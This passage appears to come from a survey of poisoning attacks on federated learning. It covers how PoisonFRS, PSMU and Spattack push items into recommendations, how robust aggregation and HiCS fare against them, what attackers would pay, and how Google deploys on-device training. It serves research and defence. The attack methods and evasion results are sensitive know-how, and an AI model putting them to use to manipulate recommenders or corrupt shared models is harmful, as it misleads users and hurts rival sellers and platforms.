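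PoisonFRS, the attack by Yin and colleagues, imitates hits without training anything. Most items are unpopular, so the average of all item embeddings should itself look like an unpopular item. The attacker takes the items that are least like this average as probable hits, averages their embeddings and multiplies the result by a factor $\lambda > 1$:

$$\mathbf{v}_t' = \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j \in P}\mathbf{v}_j$$

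Here $P$ is the set of $k$ probable hits. Every malicious client then sends the difference between $\mathbf{v}_t'$ and the promoted item's current embedding.

In the dot-product design, multiplying an item's embedding by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. If a user at (1, 0.5) gives an item at (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.8, tripling the embedding raises the score to 2.4, which is enough to outrank ordinary popular items. Tripling also makes a negative score more negative, which may be why the attack never reached more than about 80% of Yelp users, however many accounts it used.

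When 0.03% of clients were malicious (a single account on Steam) and the server used plain averaging, the PoisonFRS attack promoted items to 98% of users on Steam, 72% on Yelp and 99% on each of two larger MovieLens datasets. Robust aggregation rules made little difference, and the attack still reached 98% of Steam users under the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

A single malicious account should not be able to control the median when a couple of dozen honest clients also hold the item. But if the server samples only some clients in each round, the malicious client will sometimes be the only one that sends a gradient for an obscure item. Every aggregation rule that works item by item then returns the malicious update, and the item moves to its new embedding in one step, much as in the one-round backdoor.

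The evidence that PoisonFRS evades detection is weaker. It consists mainly of a two-dimensional plot in which fake and genuine updates for the promoted item overlap. A detector that used all the dimensions, or a client's behaviour over time, might still separate them.

### Why the attacks are hard to rank

Attackers have needed less and less knowledge over time. The results in the last column come from different models, datasets and fractions of malicious participants, so they do not show which attack is strongest.

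| Attack | Method | Knowledge needed beyond the global model | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Imitates hits | Public popularity figures | 100% on MovieLens-1M, 10% malicious |
| FedRecAttack | Estimates users | Some real users' interactions | 91% on Steam, 0.1% malicious |
| A-hum | Estimates users | None, but works best with a neural scoring network | 31% on MovieLens-100K, dot product, 5% malicious |
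| PSMU | Estimates users | None | 100% on MovieLens-1M, 0.1% malicious |
| PIECK | Either | None, but must observe several rounds | 98% on MovieLens-1M, dot product, 5% malicious |
| PoisonFRS | Imitates hits | None | 98% on Steam, 0.03% malicious |

An attack's success can vary between studies. PSMU reached every MovieLens-1M user in tests by Yuan and colleagues, but no Yelp users in tests by Yin and colleagues, even with 10% of clients malicious. Yin and colleagues attribute this failure to sparse data, which makes random histories a poor imitation of real ones. But PSMU had succeeded on Amazon Digital Music, where users have even shorter histories, so sparsity cannot be the whole explanation.

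PoisonFRS also lost its effect in a later study, *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), when tested on Steam with 0.2% of clients malicious. Those tests used a neural network to score items, and multiplying an item's embedding does not necessarily raise its score in such a network. In the same study, PipAttack reached every MovieLens-1M user with 0.1% of clients malicious, whereas its original tests on that dataset used at least 10%. An attack that failed on someone else's model may therefore still harm an operator's own.

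### Promoting an item to one group

The seller of a dubious memory supplement may want to reach only older people, who are more likely to buy it, and avoid being noticed by everyone else. Yan and colleagues designed the first attack on federated recommenders with this aim. They call it Spattack, which is also the name of an unrelated sparse-aggregation attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.

The attacker defines the target group by a set of items, such as medicines and walking sticks. A user belongs to the group if their history contains all of these items. The attacker does not know who these users are, but can guess what their embeddings look like.

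1. Each malicious client trains two kinds of synthetic user. One has the chosen items and others like them in its history, and the other has random different items.
2. It pushes the two kinds of embedding apart, because real users' tastes overlap and the groups would otherwise be hard to distinguish.
3. It raises the promoted item's score for the first kind and lowers it for the second. It also moves the promoted item toward the items that describe the group.
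4. As training continues, it adjusts the balance between promotion and demotion according to how the item currently ranks with each kind of synthetic user.

The basic objective, before the adjustments, is

$$-\sum_{i \in A}\log \hat{x}_{ij} - \sum_{i \in B}\log(1 - \hat{x}_{ij})$$

where $A$ contains the synthetic members of the target group and $B$ the synthetic outsiders. On its own this objective failed completely. ER@5 was 0% for both groups on MovieLens-1M and Steam, probably because the two sums pull the item in conflicting directions.

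The full attack reached every member of the target group on all three datasets. The malicious fraction was 0.1% on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on the other two. The table shows accuracy without and with the attack, measured by hit rate (HR@10).

| Dataset | ER@5, target group | ER@5, everyone else | ER@10, everyone else | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 100% | 6.31% | 38.40% | 8.48% → 8.17% |
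| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 3.82% | 12.28% | 7.83% → 7.85% |
| Steam | 100% | 6.28% | 57.72% | 7.97% → 7.86% |

Older attacks were less selective. On MovieLens-1M, PSMU also reached the whole target group, but its ER@5 for everyone else was 32%, and PipAttack and A-hum reached every user in both groups. To compare attacks, Yan and colleagues combine the two exposure ratios into one score, which with equal weights is

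$$\tfrac12\,\text{ER@}K(\text{target}) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(1 - \text{ER@}K(\text{others})\bigr)$$

An attack scores 50% if it has no effect or if it reaches every user. On MovieLens-1M, Spattack scored 98% for the top five, compared with 84% for PSMU.

A malicious fraction of 0.1% on MovieLens-1M is about six accounts, but the target groups were also very small. An appendix to the paper appears to give the MovieLens-100K group as seven users, and most of the percentages for that group fit this size. For example, one older attack reached 42.86% of the group, or three of the seven users. The Steam figures fit a group of 61. The MovieLens-1M figures do not all fit a single size, but they suggest a group of about 40 to 190 of the 6,040 users.

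The target groups are much smaller than the rest of the user base, so a low percentage of outsiders can be more people than a high percentage of the group. On MovieLens-100K, 6.31% of everyone else is about 59 people, so the item reached roughly eight outsiders for every member of the target group. On Steam it reached about 230 outsiders and 61 members. The attack concentrates exposure on the target group, but most of the people who saw the item were outside it. With ten recommendations per user on Steam, more than half of all other users would have seen it.

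The experiments also provide little evidence about older people or any other social group, because Yan and colleagues picked the defining items at random from those that at least a fifth of users had chosen. Members of the MovieLens groups had each rated ten particular well-known films, so they were probably very active users. Defining a group by fewer items gives the attacker a larger audience but makes the targeting less precise. When five items defined the group on MovieLens-100K, it grew to 30 users and exposure outside it rose to 10%.

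### Defences and their costs

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six general defences and one of their own against PIECK. The table shows results for the stronger version of the attack on MovieLens-100K, with 5% of clients malicious. Each cell gives ER@10 followed by the hit rate. Without an attack or a defence, the hit rate was 57.2% with the dot-product design and 45.6% with the neural network.

| Defence | Dot product | Neural scoring network |
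|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 57.7% | 100% / 45.4% |
| Clipping | 0.1% / 55.3% | 100% / 45.2% |
| Median | 0% / 54.9% | 100% / 44.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 49% / 55.9% | 100% / 45.7% |
| Krum | 0% / 51.3% | 100% / 44.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 59% / 55.7% | 100% / 45.4% |
| Bulyan | 79% / 55.3% | 100% / 44.6% |
| Changed client training | 0% / 55.9% | 0% / 43.7% |

In the dot-product design, clipping and Krum worked about as well as the median, and clipping and the median reduced accuracy by only two or three points. The new defence matters most for the neural network, where no other defence worked. The trimmed mean and Bulyan even helped the attacker in the dot-product design, slightly increasing the exposure that A-hum achieved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules remove the few honest gradients for the promoted item and weaken the training of competing items.

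Their own defence changes how honest clients train. Each client identifies the hits in the same way as PIECK does and then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i - \beta R_1 - \gamma R_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. $R_1$ is the similarity between hits and unpopular items in the client's data. Increasing it makes hits harder to imitate, because they have fewer distinctive features. $R_2$ measures how much the hits' embeddings differ from the user's own. Increasing it makes the hits poor substitutes for users.

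Both terms are necessary. In the dot-product design, $R_1$ alone stopped the stronger version of PIECK but lowered the hit rate to 54.2%, and it left the other version with 26% exposure. $R_2$ alone preserved accuracy better, but exposure stayed at 49% and 69%. With both terms, exposure was 1.3% or less. The extra training adds about half a second per round in the dot-product design and just over a second with the neural network. The server does not need to inspect individual updates, so the defence can run under secure aggregation. However, the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence, and an attacker who identified popular items from public charts would not need the model to find them.

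HiCS, the countermeasure by Yuan and colleagues, runs on the server. It clips each client's item gradients and adds them to a running total for each item. In each round, it selects the largest tenth of these totals, clips them again to their average length, and applies them. It keeps the rest for later, which delays an attack by a few accounts and gives honest gradients time to dilute it.

The second clip limits how far an item can move, no matter how many accounts push it. Suppose the server selects 370 items, and all their totals have length 1 except the promoted item's, which has length 100. The average length is about 1.27, so the promoted item moves by about 1.27 instead of 100. The table shows the highest ER@5 that PSMU reached on MovieLens-1M, with a neural scoring network, as the researchers added each part of the defence.

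| Defence | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First clip | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| First clip and delay | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Full HiCS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

HiCS did not significantly reduce accuracy on MovieLens-1M, and it slightly improved recommendations on Amazon Digital Music, where it seems to have reduced overfitting. The median and an item-by-item version of Krum also limited the exposure of items promoted by PSMU on MovieLens-1M, but they greatly reduced accuracy. On Amazon Digital Music, they reduced accuracy without stopping the attack.

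PoisonFRS still worked against HiCS. With 0.03% of clients malicious, it reached 98% of users on Steam and 70% on Yelp. This is probably because PoisonFRS always moves the item toward the same point, so the small steps HiCS permits add up, as they did when PoisonedFL defeated clipping. Yin and colleagues also let the attack run for 250 rounds, and an attacker can make up for smaller steps by taking more of them.

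The median was the most useful defence that Yan and colleagues tried against the subgroup attack, while Bulyan sometimes made the attack stronger. The median weakened the attack on the two MovieLens datasets when very few clients were malicious, but became ineffective once they made up 1% or more. By the earlier per-item formula, 1% of clients would send about 18% of the gradients for a MovieLens-1M film that no honest user had chosen. This is far from a majority, so the median again seems to protect a neural recommender less well than we would expect from that share alone. The median also noticeably lowered accuracy because it discards most honest updates. Yan and colleagues propose averaging it with a few nearby updates, which might recover some accuracy, but they did not test this.

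### Who bears the harm

Users see an item chosen for the attacker's benefit in place of one of their usual recommendations. If the item is a poor film, they waste an evening at most. The supplement seller could do more harm, as could a gambling operator, another possible attacker that Yan and colleagues mention. The operator could target users of betting apps to reach people who already gamble. An average over all users would hide the harm, because the target group may be less than 1% of them.

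Promoting an item takes recommendations away from rival sellers, because each list has a fixed number of places. An item that enters the top ten of 6,000 users displaces about 6,000 other recommendations. PSMU directly targets close substitutes, so the nearest competitors probably lose the most. A small seller with one product may struggle to prove why sales fell, especially in a federated system, where nobody can inspect the training data.

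The platform loses the trust of both groups, and the damage can outlast the attack. When users click on a promoted item, their devices add it to their histories and label it 1 in later rounds. Updates from honest clients then also raise the item's ranking, so removing the malicious accounts may no longer restore the old ranking.

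## How serious the threat is for deployed systems

In many of the experiments where malicious clients ruin a shared model, the attacker controls 10% to 30% of all clients. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that no realistic attacker could do this and that production systems are much safer than the research suggests. The team knew both sides of the problem, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max attack and two of their co-authors work at Google.

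Their argument has four premises:

1. Real attackers control a very small fraction of clients.
2. Large federations sample few clients per round, so many rounds include no attacker.
3. Most attackers can corrupt only their data and cannot craft updates.
4. Simple defences are enough to stop the attacks that remain.

The table shows the main results for plain averaging with no defence. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and Purchase contains customers' shopping histories.

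| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | Accuracy, no attack | 0.1% corrupt their data | 0.01% send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports losses of about five points for corrupted data and two for crafted updates. The tests cover only untargeted attacks, which the researchers consider the greater danger to production systems because they affect every user.

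### How many clients an attacker can afford

Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to control the devices needed to send crafted updates: buying phones for about $25 each and breaking their protections, renting a botnet of hijacked devices, or hiding code in a popular app. The attacker must then evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. A team with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or spreading ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of clients, but would probably control the server too.

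One estimate is that an attacker can realistically craft updates on at most 0.01% of clients and corrupt data on at most 0.1%. These limits are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among specialists rather than measurements.

However, an attacker pays per phone, so controlling the same percentage of the phones costs much less in a small federation. The table shows the cost of the phones alone, at $25 each.

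| Honest clients | 0.01% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $250 | $25,000 |
| 35.5 million | $89,000 | $9 million |
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $250 million |

The middle row is the number of phones available for Google's Japanese keyboard model. Google trains separate models for different languages, so someone attacking one model doesn't have to compete with all billion installations.

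The estimates also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before using federated learning. They cite a report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which suggests how easy it can be to create accounts when a service does not check devices.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared what fake and genuine clients cost an attacker. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app and real data on it, so a fake client costs $1 and a genuine one $100. They also tested a mixture, where the attacker hijacks a few genuine clients and uses a generative model to produce similar data for many fake ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 honest clients, median aggregation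 and 20% of clients malicious. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 genuine, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 genuine, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 genuine | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The attack did almost as much damage with one genuine client as with 200, even though that client held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten categories. But the low prices depend on the size of the federation. To control a fifth of the clients in the Japanese keyboard federation, an attacker would need nearly nine million fake phones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could add fake clients on a large scale to Gboard or Apple's Siri. They see the danger in less protected apps, especially those built on other companies' code.

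Streaming fraud shows that fake accounts can be profitable. In 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play his own songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts could earn about $1.2 million a year. That is about $1,160 per account, nearly ten times the price of an ordinary subscription at the time. The alleged scheme earned royalties directly rather than by changing a model, and it did not target federated learning. But someone who can profitably run a thousand accounts could also use them to promote a song.

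### What random sampling protects

A single enormous update can ruin a plain average, so the losses in the first table look surprisingly small. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that in many rounds the server picks no malicious client. In the FEMNIST test, the server collected 25,000 updates over 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of them were malicious, that would be only about two or three updates.

The reported accuracy is the best that the model reached in any round, so a model that learned well and then collapsed keeps its earlier score. An operator could get the same benefit by testing every version and releasing the best one. But training would stop making progress at the first successful attack, and the operator would have to notice this.

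Google samples far more phones than these experiments did. In its Japanese keyboard training, a malicious fraction of 0.01% would put a malicious phone in about half of all rounds, and plain averaging would fail if the malicious phones sent huge updates. For a given malicious fraction, the risk depends on how many phones are sampled in each round, even if those phones are a tiny share of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found in tests that larger rounds made crafted updates more damaging under plain averaging.

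*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reported an even more reassuring result. Its clients were 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 50 sampled per round. Under plain averaging, the attack by Fang and colleagues had no effect when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. But at 2%, at least one malicious client would be present in 64% of rounds, so the result probably depends on the attack, which may have sent much smaller updates than plain averaging allows. The server also used Adam, which may have absorbed some of the damage. The study shares two authors with *Back to the Drawing Board*, so it is not an independent replication.

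Sampling is a stronger obstacle to attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider an attack that needs at least four malicious clients among the ten sampled. The attacker would have to control 71 of 100 clients to have that many in 99% of rounds.

### Attackers who can corrupt only data

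An attacker can corrupt the data on a phone without controlling its software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues allow ten times as many malicious clients for data attacks as for attacks that require that control. In the data attacks, malicious clients trained on examples with false labels. More false examples produced larger updates, so the first table shows a worst case in which each malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 of them. Honest clients had an average of about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

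When they limited each malicious client to 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client, the losses on these two datasets became negligible, even with 1% of clients malicious and no other defence. They therefore recommend capping the amount of data each client may use. The cap should be easy to enforce against data poisoners, because data poisoners run the genuine training program, which can apply it.

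Institutions face a similar threat from their own users. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions, each training on data from many people, some of whom supplied false data. The false data had no effect under plain averaging, whether spread across all institutions or concentrated in a few. The researchers did not test crafted updates in this setting, arguing that banks and hospitals are bound by contracts and maintain their software professionally, and that most data breaches are brief thefts that leave the systems unchanged.

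This is plausible for a large federation with honest members, but much of the protection comes from the other 49 institutions. In the national laboratories' chemistry project, a compromised laboratory would have only three honest partners.

### Whether simple defences are enough

There is strong evidence that clipping protects against untargeted attacks. When Shejwalkar and colleagues used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. That is 100 times the highest share they consider realistic for attackers who craft their updates. They also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious to see whether the effects of slow poisoning would accumulate. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with clipping.

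Clipping also takes little compute because the server checks each update only once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients. Some other defences reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, clipping and plain averaging both reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for Bulyan, 64.1% for the certified defence CRFL and 46.9% for Krum.

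Backdoors are harder to dismiss. An appendix to *Back to the Drawing Board* acknowledges that simply mislabelling data can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors on rare inputs got past clipping when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. That share is above the proposed limits, but an attacker could reach it in a small federation.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under conditions less favourable to attackers than those in the original studies. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and sampled ten at random in each round. Clients had different data and computing power, and some lost their connections. Attackers could not scale up their updates or see those of honest clients. The researchers averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training instead of using only the final round.

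Results varied greatly across attacks and datasets. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, rare-input backdoors worked consistently, but split triggers, one-round replacement and Neurotoxin did poorly at every fraction of malicious clients. On Purchase, split triggers worked well at one fraction, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker.

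The study by Chen and colleagues is the most useful independent check on the claim that researchers exaggerate the threat, and it partly supports that claim. They conclude that backdoors remain a real danger but are less reliable than earlier papers suggest. However, their server used no defence, and even their smallest fraction of malicious participants was ten times the proposed limit for data poisoning. The study therefore does not show what a much smaller group could do against a server that uses clipping.

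Recommenders are a more serious exception. PoisonFRS needed only one account on the Steam dataset. That dataset is tiny by commercial standards, but an obscure item can have few honest clients on a large platform too. An attacker limited to 0.01% of ten million users would still have 1,000 accounts, far more than the number of honest interactions for some obscure items.

Later untargeted attacks such as PoisonedFL and XFED need less knowledge or coordination than those that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, but in the main tests of these later attacks, the attacker controlled a large share of the clients. Mouri and colleagues also tested XFED on 10,000 clients, with 1% sampled per round, and the damage grew as they raised the malicious fraction from 1% to 30%. An attack that needs less knowledge is easier to prepare, but these experiments do not show that a few malicious phones could seriously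 harm a large federation.

### Flaws in how researchers test defences

Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found six common flaws. They then repeated some of the tests to measure how much the flaws matter.

| Flaw | How common | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST, an easy dataset | About 30% of papers | With 20% malicious, the trimmed mean lost under 1% on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
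| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% | Making clients' data more different cut accuracy under attack from 80% to 59% on images of clothing |
| Using a slow training method | About 40% | An attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% in a slow run, but only from 98% to 96% in a fast one |
| Ignoring large federations of phones | About 76% | Some defences need a history that most phones never build up |
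| Using only simple attacks | About 40% | Khan and colleagues' own attack evaded FLDetector in nearly every test |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | About 96% | Good averages can hide poor results for individual clients |

The choice of dataset can reverse a result. FLDetector identified every malicious client on MNIST and on the clothing images, even after the researchers had slightly altered the data, but it identified none on FEMNIST. Handwriting differs more between honest people than randomly divided digits differ between clients, so malicious updates were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

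Khan and colleagues questioned whether FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, is worth the resources it uses. In one comparison, it restored accuracy to about 76%, while retraining from scratch reached about 80% with the same amount of work for clients. Storing the updates from one slow MNIST run took roughly 200 gigabytes.

Most of these flaws make defences look better than they are. The slow training method and an unrealistically large share of malicious clients make them look worse, the former because it gives attackers more rounds in which to do damage. A paper can easily combine errors in both directions, for example by giving 20% of clients to an attacker who only mislabels MNIST digits. Its result is then weak evidence of how much damage a skilled attacker with ten phones, or an unskilled one with ten thousand, could do.

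### What companies train on devices

Google gives the most detailed account of its own systems. *Federated Learning in Practice* lists next-word prediction, sentence completion and emoji suggestion in Gboard, as well as spoken wake-word detection, text selection on Android and suggested replies in Messages. Xu and Zhang (2025) state in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model that learns from user data uses federated learning with differential privacy.

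These models therefore have the simple defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, although Google describes it as a privacy measure. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that Google clipped updates and added noise when it trained a Spanish model in 2020 for users in Spain. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes secure aggregation, limits on how often a phone takes part, and a way to estimate the clipping limit automatically.

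The formal privacy guarantee adds little protection against poisoning. Google has launched more than thirty Gboard models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. The guarantee allows one malicious client to multiply the probability of a harmful result by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.7 at the lower end and about 880,000 at the upper end. The larger factor would raise a one-in-a-million probability to about 88%. Clipping still limits what one client can do in practice, but that limit does not follow from the guarantee.

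Under secure aggregation, phones have to clip their own updates, and a modified app could skip this step. *Federated Learning in Practice* acknowledges that even verifying work done on clients "can be difficult". Google's newer server-side training would prevent a modified app from skipping the clipping.

Google is also using more artificial text. Xu and Zhang report that pre-training on text written by a large language model improved next-word accuracy by a relative 22.8% over pre-training on web text. Training on users' own typing afterwards was still essential. Google now also uses small models trained on phones to weight the artificial examples it uses to tune the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. A poisoned small model could therefore affect a large one that never trained on phones, but only by changing how much those examples count, and Google can inspect the examples.

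Some related systems collect statistics instead of training models. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes one that finds words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) combine secure aggregation with trusted hardware to measure how well features on Android phones work. Attackers could use fake phones to distort these statistics too, without having to craft a model update.

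Less public information is available about other companies. *Federated Learning in Practice* mentions production systems at Apple and Meta, including Apple Photos' use of federated statistics to identify popular scenes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add speech recognition for Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. They also state that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in production when they wrote.

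The software available to smaller operators seems to have few defences built in. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and found robust aggregation in only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the open-source project Flower. That count probably understates the protection available, since 12 of the 14 offer differential privacy, which normally includes clipping. The comparison covers only what the software can do, and an operator may leave either feature switched off.

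None of these accounts describes a large recommender for films, music or products that trains on users' devices. Emoji suggestion comes closest, but its catalogue is small and nobody earns money when an emoji becomes more popular. The most alarming results about recommenders therefore concern a kind of system that large companies may not yet run.

### The incident record

No attack on a live federated system appears to be publicly documented. The studies of practical risk, including the one with "in the wild" in its title, use simulations. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists all involved centralised systems.

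A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety because many attacks would be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may be unable to tell that it could have reached 85%. They suggest that a competitor might want to cause such a loss. Backdoors are even harder to notice, and secure aggregation hides the updates that could confirm a suspicion. A company that discovered an attack might also prefer not to announce it.

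A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that a system hasn't been attacked when attacks are more likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers have poisoned a system. Hearing of no attack on it would lower that estimate to 2.4% if 90% of attacks became public, but only to 19% if 5% did.

The lack of reported attacks is evidence against crude attacks on the best-known systems, since millions of people would notice if their keyboards suddenly suggested nonsense. It may also reflect a lack of motive, because attackers would earn little by making strangers' keyboards slightly worse. They would have a much stronger motive to attack a shop or streaming service that trained its recommender on customers' devices.
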